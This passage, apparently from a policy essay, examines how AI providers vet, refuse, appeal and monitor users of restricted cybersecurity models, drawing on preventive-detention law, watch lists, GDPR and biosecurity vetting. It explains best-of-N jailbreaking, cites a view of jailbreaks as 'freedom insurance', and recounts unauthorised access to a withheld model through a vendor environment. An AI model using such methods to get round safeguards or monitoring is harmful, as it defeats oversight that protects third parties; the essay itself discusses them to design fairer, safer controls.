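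A provider can also refuse a licence without expressing blame. Mayson makes a similar point in *Collateral Consequences and the Preventive State*, that many civil consequences of a conviction are not intended as censure. A provider can avoid insulting applicants needlessly by telling them it could not confirm enough to approve them, if that is true, and by keeping words such as "dangerous" out of records that other companies might see.

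The comparison with licences doesn't justify every ground for refusal. Everyone takes the same driving test, and an officer who refuses someone a gun licence needs some evidence that the applicant might misuse the gun. A score that relies on age or nationality still singles people out for something other than their own conduct.

### When a refusal becomes a deprivation

Someone defending a provider could argue that refusing applicants a permission does not wrong them, because they keep everything they had before they applied. On this view, a restriction wrongs people only if it takes away something they are entitled to, and nobody is entitled to have a company's model write an exploit for them. *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* (2019) draws a related distinction between freedom from interference and a claim on others. According to the paper, it is hard to argue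 that freedom of expression gives anyone a right to use a particular social media platform.

The weak point is the claim that nobody is entitled to the capability. Duff acknowledges a similar problem with driving. Where public transport is inadequate, people without a licence are shut out of an essential part of modern life, which makes a strict licensing scheme less just. So what people can fairly claim depends partly on what they need to live and work.

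A capability can become necessary for work within a few months. If a restricted model cuts a penetration test from ten days to four, approved testers can charge for less than half as much time. A refused tester has the same skills but may lose most of their clients. They could use an open-weight model, but may still work much more slowly than their competitors.

Refusal can also leave people less safe than they were before the capability existed. A small clinic may have had adequate defences against last year's attackers, but not against attackers with better tools. A provider whose technology helped create that danger arguably owes the clinic more than an uninvolved company does. The provider could meet much of this obligation by offering a scanning service, without giving the clinic the capability, but this would not help a penetration tester, whose job is to carry out the attacks.

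Removing someone's access is harder to justify than refusing a new applicant, because people organise their work around the tools they have. Duff would revoke a licence only for lost competence or serious misconduct. The OpenAI users who lost access through a technical fault and then failed a new check had not necessarily shown either.

### The liberty argument about guardrails

Guardrails are restrictions that developers build into a technology to prevent misuse. In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Mills (2024) argues that an unlimited authority to impose them is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom. Mills accepts guardrails only if they prevent accidental misuse or are a proportionate means of stopping people from using the technology to violate others' rights. Mills acknowledges that some misuse will follow but thinks liberty is worth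 it.

Warning a user before a program erases a disk guards against an accident, and refusing to help attack a hospital protects other people's rights. A company that blocked lawful satire because it disliked the jokes would have neither justification. Restricting exploit-writing has an acceptable purpose, so under Mills's principle the dispute is about whether the restriction is proportionate, which depends partly on how many harmless people lose access and how much it matters to them.

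Choosing users by their social value is harder to justify under this principle. OpenAI's preference for applicants who could do more to strengthen cybersecurity makes sense if it can review only a limited number of applications. But if it could safely admit two equally honest researchers, refusing the one with the less useful project would not prevent an accident or a violation of anyone's rights.

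*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) presents a more radical, libertarian view as an alternative to its own. On this view, it may not be developers' place to decide what adults can obtain, and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) are a kind of "freedom insurance". The argument is reasonable for information that mainly endangers the person who asks for it. It works badly for exploits, which can be used to attack a hospital whose patients never agreed to the risk.

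### A private company's freedom to choose its customers

The presumption of innocence mainly restrains the state, and AI providers are companies. A company can usually decide whom to serve, but Duff thinks private citizens have duties of trust too. It would be wrong for a shopkeeper to turn someone away just because of an old conviction, but not for serious misbehavior in the shop. Duff also allows people to ask for assurances before a transaction that leaves them vulnerable. An AI provider can fairly ask for them, although the people most at risk are usually not part of the transaction.

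A seller's freedom to choose its customers matters less to the public when there are many sellers. Suppose two providers offer a capability, and each wrongly refuses 10% of 100,000 harmless applicants. About 1,000 people will be refused by both if the providers' mistakes are unrelated, but as many as 10,000 could be if the providers use identical criteria. Shared lists of banned users, which Feldman and colleagues recommend for biological tools, would likewise spread one host's mistakes to the others.

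*Private Censorship and Structural Dominance* discusses the near-total exclusion of the American broadcaster Alex Jones by private companies. Jones relied on social media to bring customers to his shop. Most mainstream platforms banned him in 2018 for persistently breaking their rules, and virtually all of them have resisted his attempts to return. The paper argues that such platforms should have obligations to their users under freedom of expression. Jones lost his accounts because of his own conduct, but a provider that refuses an applicant because of a score can't give that reason.

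*Digital Domination* (2025) raises a different concern, based on republican liberty. On this view, people lack freedom when they are subject to arbitrary and unaccountable power, and protecting their freedom means giving them ways to hold the powerful to account. A tester whose income depends on one provider is in a weak position even if that provider has always been generous, because it could withdraw access at any time without answering to anyone.

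Government involvement further weakens the argument that a provider may choose its own customers. Anthropic and the US government together examine applicants for the company's highest cybersecurity level. If officials influence the decision to refuse someone, the duties that Ashworth and Zedner describe apply even if the company issues the refusal. A provider's freedom to choose its customers therefore justifies a refusal only when the choice is its own and the applicant can get something similar elsewhere.

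### Conditions both sides could accept

Defenders of the presumption and people who put prevention first disagree about detention, but they could accept the same conditions for refusing an AI capability.

The capability must threaten serious harm to others, not merely embarrass the provider. Help with breaking into hospitals or making a virus more dangerous meets this condition.

Refusal must also be necessary. It is unnecessary if attackers can already download an equally capable model, or if a better classifier could block the harmful requests and allow the rest. Anthropic needed only a better classifier to let through most of the biology questions it used to reroute.

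The provider should choose the least restrictive measure that works. Douglas notes that this is normally expected of quarantine, and that some writers would also compensate the people confined. Beyleveld and Brownsword include both ideas in their principles of just punishment, which they use as a benchmark for preventive measures. A provider could offer an applicant it doubts a lower access level or a period of closely monitored use before considering outright refusal.

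A provider could compensate everyone it refuses without knowing which applicants are harmless, because nearly all of them are. In the earlier example, a $200 credit for each of the 10,007 people refused would cost about $2 million, of which only $1,600 would go to misusers. The credit should cover only the public model or a scanning service, so that it doesn't help anyone get around the refusal.

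Finally, applicants should be able to meet the criteria by their own conduct. They can earn a certification, report flaws responsibly or use a lower access level well for six months, but they cannot change their age or where they were born. Anthropic's rule that individuals cannot get Red Team Access does poorly by this standard, since a person can get round it only by joining or setting up an organisation.

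A provider that follows this last condition may approve a few more people who will misuse the capability. Attackers can also earn certificates and behave well for six months, and some of the unchangeable traits the provider must ignore do help to predict crime, as age did for reoffending. For most cybersecurity work, that risk seems acceptable because the condition gives honest people a way to get access. For a capability that could start an epidemic, it may not be, and a provider might then have to refuse people who have met every condition within their control. It should treat such refusals as Duff treats detention before trial, as an exception that leaves it owing something to the people it turns away.

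## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and limiting the provider's discretion

Applicants need to know a provider's criteria to act in ways that meet them, and they need a way to have mistaken refusals reviewed. A fair procedure would therefore include criteria published in advance, reasons for a refusal, a chance to respond, a second decision-maker and a time limit. The provider should also disclose how well its method of judging applicants works. Otherwise, a reviewer could follow every step correctly while using a test that predicts nothing, and applicants would be unable to show that the test was flawed.

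### How the current schemes compare

| Safeguard | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed lists of evidence, but no guarantee of approval for those who have it | Exact account requirements for individuals; otherwise general factors |
| Reasons for refusal | None promised | Support cannot describe the checks behind a result |
| Chance to answer | New application after seven days | Another attempt, if the verification system offers one |
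| Second decision-maker | None mentioned | Support cannot override a decision |
| Time limit | Targets of two days and two weeks for the lower levels; none for the highest | None |
| Disclosure of accuracy | No published error rates | No published error rates |

Anthropic does better on criteria and timing, but its review times are only targets, and an applicant has no remedy if a review overruns. It suggests that refused applicants reapply when something has changed or their evidence is stronger. But a firm that isn't told why it was refused has to guess which evidence to strengthen, and nothing ensures that a different person will read the new application. Anthropic already hears appeals against account bans, so reviewing refusals seems feasible too.

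OpenAI's practice is further from its stated aims. In April 2026 it promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automation, and wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet OpenAI reviews each request and considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, a question on which two reviewers could easily disagree. Some individuals may have Daybreak Red, the upper access level, "as an exception", but they cannot apply for it, which favours people the company already knows.

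A reviewer who judges case by case could make allowances for a talented researcher with unusual credentials whom a fixed rule would exclude. The provider can keep this flexibility within limits by publishing the grounds for exceptions and letting anyone request one.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the forum thread by a security researcher whom OpenAI refused, a support agent replied that verification did not allow "retries or appeals". OpenAI's help page, however, allows another attempt when the system offers one. The page also describes a better process for users who lose access because their plan or security settings no longer qualify. OpenAI sends them a notice naming the requirement that changed, and they can fix the problem and reapply.

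Both companies keep broad powers to withdraw access. Anthropic may do so "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That condition limits the grounds for withdrawal, but Anthropic alone judges whether a violation occurred. An earlier version of OpenAI's terms for organisations was broader, allowing any action the company considered necessary "to preserve the safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business", including ending access without a refund. The words "or its business" could cover commercial motives unrelated to misuse.

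A provider needs to be able to immediately cut off a user who is attacking a hospital. It could still begin with a suspension, tell the user why and hear their answer within a few days before making the withdrawal permanent. Neither company's published terms promise this. Anthropic already has one penalty with a clear cause and remedy. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console (75 for Red Team Access, 25 for Specialized Access) loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

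OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's measures will not prevent all misuse but calls the reduction in risk meaningful. The company does not appear to have published a figure that would let anyone check the reduction.

### The withheld report in the Benbrika case

An Australian court case shows what can happen when the party relying on a risk tool also controls the evidence against the tool. A jury convicted Abdul Nacer Benbrika in 2008 of terrorism offences that included directing a terrorist organisation, and his 15-year sentence ended in November 2020. Australian law allows a court to keep a convicted terrorist in prison after the sentence ends if it is satisfied to a high degree of probability that the person poses an unacceptable risk of committing another serious terrorism offence, and that no less restrictive measure would work. In December 2020 the Supreme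 Court of Victoria ordered that he be held for three more years.

Benbrika argued that, apart from exceptional cases, the constitution allows imprisonment only as punishment for a crime. The High Court rejected this argument in February 2021 by five judges to two (Human Rights Law Centre, *High Court upholds power to detain terrorist offenders*, 2021). According to the court's own summary, *Minister for Home Affairs v Benbrika* (2021), the majority regarded the detention as protective and compared it with confining people who have an infectious disease. Naylor (2024), in *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code*, adds that the leading judgment noted several safeguards in the law, including the government's duty to look for and disclose information that counted against an order.

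The government had already breached that duty. In May 2020, the Department of Home Affairs received an evaluation it had commissioned from Corner and Taylor, which found that the VERA-2R checklist predicted poorly. The department withheld the evaluation, although the validity of the risk assessment was a central issue when the court ordered Benbrika's detention that December.

The report was discovered because Grant Donaldson noticed it on Corner's web page. Donaldson was then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, whose job is to review whether Australia's security laws are necessary and proportionate. He used compulsory powers to obtain the report. Its existence became public in November 2022, and Benbrika applied for a review of the detention order the next month.

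Justice Hollingworth of the Victorian Supreme Court released Benbrika under supervision in December 2023 and published full reasons in June 2024. In them, the judge called the department's explanation "utterly disingenuous" and found that people there had understood how damaging the report could be. Correspondence showed that the researchers had been under pressure to rewrite it in the department's favour. The judge set one year of supervision instead of the three the government wanted, partly so that the government would not benefit from not disclosing the report.

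Hollingworth still found that Benbrika posed an unacceptable risk of radicalising others, although the government's expert had rated the overall risk "moderate-low" and Benbrika's expert had called it minuscule. Discrediting a tool does not prove that the person it assessed is harmless. The court must then decide on the remaining evidence, as it should have been able to do in 2020.

Donaldson's 2023 review, INSLM's *Division 105A (and related provisions) of the Criminal Code Act 1995 (Cth)*, recommended abolishing post-sentence detention for terrorist offenders. In the introduction, Donaldson doubted that anyone knew whether such laws had made Australians safer. The Strategist's *Protecting Australians from convicted terrorists* calls the proposal a misjudgement and defends detention as part of a wider system that includes prevention and rehabilitation.

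Donaldson also proposed changes that supporters of detention could accept. According to INSLM's *Statement*, the duty to disclose would expressly cover expert reports that cast doubt on the government's evidence, and officials would have to swear to the steps they had taken to comply. AAP's *Probe of Dutton overseeing terror case document failure* reports that the government later appointed a former judge, Alan Robertson, to inquire into the non-disclosure.

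A similar failure emerged in 2025, when the government sought another order. 11 St James' *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2)* (2025), a note by the chambers of a barrister who represented the federal police commissioner, describes two documents that undermined the government's psychiatric expert and reached Benbrika's side only immediately before and during the trial. Two reviewers had decided what to disclose, but nothing required a third opinion when they disagreed, so in practice the decision fell to a single lawyer. An AI provider that adds a second reviewer should settle in advance who decides when the two disagree.

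The Australian disclosure duty applies to the government, not to private AI providers. But it failed even though it was legally required in court proceedings, so a company's voluntary promise to be open deserves less confidence. Before a study of its vetting begins, a provider could commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. It could also let an outside evaluator inspect its internal studies, including those with unfavourable results. If a study showed that having a company email address did not predict good conduct, applicants refused for lacking one should be told.

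### Watch lists and the right to reply

The US No Fly List is closer to a trusted-access scheme, because it stops people from doing something specific without imprisoning them. In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 people who had been denied boarding challenged the government's complaints procedure, under which the government would neither confirm that they were on the list nor give a reason.

In June 2014 a federal court in Oregon ruled that this violated the constitutional right to due process. The court weighed how much the people had lost, how likely the procedure was to produce mistakes, and the burden that better safeguards would place on the government. Being unable to fly was a serious loss, and people who did not know the allegations could not correct them. The court ordered a procedure with notice and a chance to submit evidence, but did not require the government to reveal every secret. The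 government could provide an unclassified summary or show the evidence to a lawyer with security clearance.

The government later told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. It also changed the procedure so that US citizens and permanent residents could learn whether they were listed and, where possible, receive a summary of the reasons. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the revised procedure in *Kashem v. Barr*, although the government still withheld some of its evidence.

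Constitutional due process restrains American governments, so *Latif* does not bind a private AI provider that makes its own decisions. If officials effectively decided to refuse someone, the applicant could try to sue the government, but would also have to show that the refusal took away a constitutionally protected liberty or property interest. Access to a new AI tool may not qualify. The same weighing is still useful to a provider, because the burden of telling applicants what they are accused of is small compared with the mistakes it can correct.

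### European rules on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation binds private companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those cases, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

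The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under a narrower reading, a company could escape the rule by buying its predictions from someone else.

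This could matter to AI providers that use outside companies to check applicants. If a contractor's software calculated a fraud score and the provider nearly always followed it, the contractor could count as making the decision under Article 22. A human reviewer who approved each result without examining it would probably not change that.

The regulation covers AI providers that offer their services to people in the EU, including American ones. It protects individuals, so the independent German researcher who applied to Anthropic could rely on it, but a testing firm generally could not. A court would have to decide whether losing access to a security tool affects someone as significantly as losing a loan, which is more plausible for a person who earns a living from bug bounties than for a hobbyist. It would also have to decide whether software alone had made the decision, since OpenAI reviews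 requests before enabling access.

If Article 22 does apply, OpenAI would need someone who can change or explain a result, which its support desk cannot do. Automating more of the process makes it less likely that a reviewer will favour a friend, but more likely that OpenAI will need to offer people in Europe an appeal to a human.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

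### Explaining a refusal without teaching attackers

A provider that explains its refusals risks telling an attacker what to change. The size of the risk depends on the reason given. Suppose a fraudster's application fails because of one of five documents, and the fraudster can correct one at a time and reapply every seven days. A fraudster who knows which document failed can succeed after a week, while one who has to guess needs three attempts on average, so withholding the reason delays the fraud by about two weeks. It delays an honest applicant with an expired certificate by just as long, and it doesn't delay a fraudster who can replace all five documents at once.

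Keeping the reason for a refusal secret is more valuable when the refusal rests on a hidden signal. If the provider told an attacker that it had linked them to a banned account through a shared payment card, the attacker would use another card next time and the provider would lose a way to detect many other attackers.

The provider can often explain a refusal without revealing how it detected the problem. It can tell one applicant that a certificate has expired, and another that earlier requests appeared to target a company's server without permission, without naming the software that flagged them. The second applicant could then reply with a contract authorizing the test. Telling applicants only that their account is "ineligible" conceals little more about the provider's methods and gives honest applicants nothing to respond to.

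When even a summary would reveal too much, an independent reviewer can examine the whole file. The Australian Attorney-General's Department announced a similar role for special advocates in response to an earlier recommendation by the monitor. They would take part in proceedings over control orders, which restrict terrorism suspects who remain free, when the government withheld sensitive security information. The advocates could then challenge secret evidence that the suspect could not see.

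This is a weaker safeguard than disclosure, because the applicant may be the only person who knows the innocent explanation. A reviewer may see an attack on a server and not realise that the applicant owns the server and uses it for practice. The reviewer should therefore be able to question the applicant without exposing the source. Some information may have to stay secret even then. 11 St James' *Attorney-General of the Commonwealth v Nacer Benbrika* describes a 2025 ruling in which the court accepted that revealing certain intelligence would be catastrophic for national security.

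An appeal also has to separate harmless people from misusers better than the original decision did. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, the provider refused 9,999 harmless people and 8 misusers, or about 1,250 to one. If preventing one misuse is worth 10,000 wrongful refusals, and both groups are equally likely to appeal, then appeals do more good than harm only if a harmless person is more than eight times as likely to succeed as a misuser.

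Rereading the same file more sympathetically would probably fail that test, because it would help misusers as well as harmless people. New evidence, such as confirmation from clients, could pass it. If everyone appealed and such evidence led the reviewer to admit 40% of the harmless people but only 4% of the misusers, about 4,000 harmless people would gain access, along with an average of 0.3 misusers. Appeals are therefore most useful against factual mistakes, which honest people can disprove, and less useful against doubts about someone's intentions.

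A provider could report its refusal rates, how long decisions took and how many appeals succeeded. Publishing these statistics carries little risk, because knowing that 12% of applicants are refused would not show an attacker how to get approved. The provider might have to combine categories at its highest level of access, where a single refusal could identify an organisation. A high rate of successful appeals would suggest problems with the original decisions, although people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

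### Who should decide

In most current schemes, the provider decides who gets access. It can see how people use its models, knows what each model can do and can act within minutes. It also has its own interests, since it earns money from the customers it approves and takes the blame for a public disaster. Applicants have little protection when the same company writes the rules, applies them and hears any complaint.

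The US government helps Anthropic review applicants for Specialized Access, but Anthropic's guide does not name the agency or explain whether officials can veto an applicant. The government's role expanded in June 2026, when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), which called the government's vetting of AI products unprecedented.

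GPT-5.6 Sol no longer requires special approval, but for a time, access to this general-purpose model depended partly on government officials. Neither company appears to have published the criteria used. A refused customer could not have known whether OpenAI or the government had objected, or what evidence would answer the objection.

There is a good case for involving the state when the danger is a hostile intelligence service. Officials may know that a laboratory is a front when a provider could not tell from the laboratory's paperwork. They also answer to courts and legislatures in ways that a company does not. But a government can favour its allies, punish its critics or put its own companies ahead of foreign hospitals. The Benbrika case shows that officials may hide the weaknesses of a method even from a court. Officials also could not examine in depth the hundreds of thousands of organisations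 and people who may need advanced cyber capabilities.

Professional bodies are better at judging competence. Anthropic already accepts accreditation from CREST, an industry body for security testing. Every provider could accept a professional licence, and the body that issued it could investigate complaints and expel members. Medicine works roughly like this. But many good security researchers are self-taught and belong to no professional body, and established firms that controlled admission could keep out cheaper competitors. A body that certifies skill also has no special ability to predict whether a skilled person will turn to crime.

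The work could be divided according to these strengths. Professional bodies can certify skills, as long as applicants have another way to prove them. The provider can decide ordinary applications under published criteria, with appeals going to an independent panel that several providers pay for jointly. The panel could only confirm or reverse a refusal that one provider had already made, so it would not spread that provider's mistakes to the others, as a shared list of banned users would. Legislation could require reasons, deadlines and disclosure of error rates without letting ministers choose providers' customers.

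The state should influence individual decisions only at the highest access levels, where it may have evidence that nobody else has. If officials object to an applicant, they should do so in writing, and the provider should tell the applicant that officials were involved unless this would expose an investigation. An applicant who isn't told cannot know whether to complain to the provider or take the government to court.

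## Monitoring approved users and keeping access from spreading

A provider approves an applicant on the evidence it has at the time, but approved access can still lead to misuse later. A tester with a clean record may run into debt and decide to sell an exploit. A user may lend a login to a friend, or a thief may steal it. Some misusers also get past the vetting, as two did among the 100,000 applicants in the example scheme. Stricter vetting would catch some of them, but it would do little about users who change or accounts that other people start using.

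### The Mythos incident of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of what attackers could do with it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online forum that gathers information on unreleased models began using it the day it was announced. The group reportedly found the model using previously leaked information and help from someone at one of Anthropic's contractors.

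Bloomberg News reported this on 21 April, after the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group had used the model continuously since its release and, according to Bloomberg, still had access. The group had not used it for cyberattacks and described its motive as curiosity.

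Anthropic had a relationship with the contractor, but most of the people using the model were strangers who had never applied for access. They apparently came in through a supplier, so better checks on Project Glasswing's partners would not have kept them out. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests the company may have learned of the access from journalists and not from its own monitoring.

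David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. For example, suppose 100 organisations each give access to 75 people, and each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose. The expected number of leaks is then 1.5 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 78%. Limiting access to 25 people per organisation would lower that chance to about 39% without excluding any organisation.

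### Limiting who can use an approved account

Both companies' published terms try to keep access with the people they approved.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people have access | Caps of 75 and 25 users at the two higher levels, all from the team named in the application | Only staff with a valid need; the customer's administrators choose them |
| Someone steals a key or login | Keys replaced at least every seven days | Single sign-on for Daybreak Red; listed network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
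| Access spreads to unrelated work | A separate workspace or role for each access level | A separate internal project, with Daybreak off by default |
| A customer passes access on | Separate approval for each service or product | No resale or use in customers' products; a separate partner programme |

The keys in the table are strings of characters that let a program use an account, and they work for anyone who has them. A thief who steals a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. In the case from Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a customer's stolen key for about three weeks. Replacing the key weekly would have limited this to a week, unless the attacker could also steal the new key.

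A few days is still long enough for an automated attack, so both companies are adding further restrictions. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access. It recommends that programs instead prove where they are running to receive a temporary credential. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that, by default, programs can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has listed. This stops a thief who tries to use a stolen key from another address, but not one who has already broken into the customer's network.

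Separate workspaces limit the damage from a careless or compromised account, because most of an organisation's work is done without the restricted capability. They also make odd behaviour easier to notice. A request about a hospital's network stands out in a workspace that five people use to test one company's payment system, but it could easily go unnoticed among requests from a thousand programmers. In OpenAI's Codex coding app, approved users have to switch Daybreak on before a request, so their everyday programming stays under the standard safeguards.

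The limits on serving customers prevent approved users from passing their access to people the provider has not checked. A security firm that put its access behind a public website, for example, could serve thousands of such people. Anthropic treats offering any such service without its approval as grounds for removal.

Contracts can also help with changes after approval. The participant terms in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language application page that predates the Daybreak name, make the customer responsible for everything done with its credentials. They also require the customer to report suspected unauthorised use immediately and to tell OpenAI about material changes to the information in its application. These duties work when an honest manager notices that an employee has shared a login. They would have been less useful in the Mythos incident if the person at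 the contractor who knew about the access was the one who provided it.

### Safeguards that remain after approval

Anthropic relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards for members of the Cyber Verification Program. An approved penetration tester who asks for help with a biological virus meets the same limits as the public, so mistakenly approving someone for cybersecurity work does not also give them access to dangerous capabilities in other fields.

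Fewer safeguards remain for approved users' cybersecurity requests. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Daybreak's expansion that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tells users on its help page that most existing safeguards still apply. Both statements can be true if approval lifts the automatic blocks and leaves the model's training, the usage rules and other monitoring in place, but an applicant would struggle to tell from them what OpenAI still checks.

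A classifier can also keep recording the requests it no longer blocks for approved users. A tester can then write an exploit without interruption, while the provider still learns that someone using the account wrote one. Recording suits approved users better than blocking, because many of their legitimate requests look dangerous and blocking those would defeat the purpose of the scheme. The classifier should still block requests so dangerous that nobody should get an answer until a person has reviewed them.

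### Why providers want to keep records

Checking each request as it arrives and then discarding it misses attacks that consist of many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of passing the safeguards, an attacker who tries 500 has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Each refusal looks unremarkable by itself, so the provider needs stored records to notice that one account has sent hundreds of nearly identical requests.

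Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests and answers for its Mythos-class models for 30 days. This applies even to most business customers who previously had zero data retention, under which the provider discards content after processing it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that sophisticated misuse can span several accounts, and that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

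Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise. If an attacker spreads a project over six months, the records never contain more than about a sixth of it at once, unless an early request triggers a flag, since Anthropic may keep flagged requests longer. A provider could delete full conversations after a month but keep a brief summary of each account's flagged activity for a year.

Monitoring has the same base-rate problem as vetting. If 10,000 approved users send 50 requests each per day and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000, reviewers get 500 false alarms daily. Grouping flags by account helps, because a harmless user's false alarms are usually scattered over unrelated tasks. A false alarm also harms the user less than a wrongful refusal, if a reviewer looks at the record before anyone suspends the account.

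### The cost to privacy

The records kept for monitoring are sensitive even if everyone involved is honest. A penetration tester's conversations may contain a client's source code and a list of flaws the client has not yet fixed. Anyone who stole a month of these records from a provider would have instructions for breaking into many organisations, so keeping records to guard against misuse also gives attackers a reason to target the provider.

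LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for unfiltered models. An approved tester can agree to this, although agreement means less when the tester's income depends on access. The tester's clients have not agreed unless the tester asked them, so providers should require approved firms to tell clients what the provider stores.

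By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Some customers still could not accept having their conversations retained, particularly in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

In August 2026 OpenAI offered an alternative, which its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The following month Anthropic announced its own answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Stack noted that Anthropic would still monitor use but would let customers decide where to keep the data.

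| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI in a form that only the customer can decrypt |
| Who examines a flag | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |
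| Main weakness | Outsiders hold sensitive records | A dishonest customer reviews itself | OpenAI cannot see whether flagged work was legitimate |

Anthropic's newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends alerts about possible misuse to the customer. This suits a bank when someone steals an employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief and knows what its staff normally do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to pay staff to handle the alerts. But if the customer is a front company for a hostile government, the alerts go to the people responsible for the misuse.

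OpenAI can act against a front company because it receives a signal and can decide on enforcement without the customer's help. The signal is less informative for approved security teams than for ordinary businesses, because "exploit development, high severity" could describe either a crime or a penetration tester's routine work. An honest firm can clear up a mistake by sharing the underlying conversation, but it has to give up some privacy to do so.

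Where the provider knows the customer well and the access level is low, it seems reasonable to let content stay with the customer. At the highest levels, somebody independent of the customer, though not necessarily from the provider, should be able to read flagged content. An outside inspector could examine the records on the customer's own systems and report only whether the work was authorised. OpenAI already combines privacy with some monitoring at this level, since it tells GPT-6 Cyber customers who use zero data retention, on its help page, to check that Private Safety Processing is set up.

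### The anthrax letters and the approved insider

Caps and short-lived keys do not stop an approved user who decides to do harm. The United States has dealt with that problem for longer in biology than in AI. It regulates "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that includes the bacterium that causes anthrax. Everyone who wants to handle one must first pass an FBI check for facts that legally bar them, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. The check is mostly verification, and an approval lasts at most three years.

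Congress created this universal check in 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in September and October 2001. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. The FBI check did not yet exist when Ivins is supposed to have sent the letters, but he went on working with dangerous pathogens for years after it began, which suggests that it would not have stopped the attacks.

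Ivins died in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. The FBI had relied partly on genetic evidence that linked the spores to a flask Ivins was responsible for. In *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011), a National Research Council committee found the evidence consistent with such a link but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

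Investigators also pointed to laboratory entry records, which showed Ivins working alone at unusual hours shortly before the letters went out. Whoever sent the letters, those records existed in 2001 but became important only years later. Logs that nobody reviews at the time can help a later investigation, but they can't prevent an attack. The case also shows that suspicion can fall on the wrong person. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the institute, before the government cleared him and paid a settlement worth millions of dollars.

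In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered whether everyone with access to select agents should go through a personnel reliability programme. The military uses such programmes for people who handle nuclear weapons. They combine medical and psychological evaluation with drug tests and continuing observation. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, the board advised against a national programme. It found too little evidence that these measures reduce the threat from insiders to justify the burden, and worried about harm to research. It preferred careful hiring, attentive managers and a culture in which colleagues report worrying behaviour.

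A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later reviewed Ivins's medical records and concluded instead that this history should have ruled out a security clearance. But the panel knew that the FBI blamed him, so hindsight may have made the warning signs look clearer than they were. In 2012 the government chose a middle course, requiring laboratories with the most dangerous agents to assess people's suitability before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterwards.

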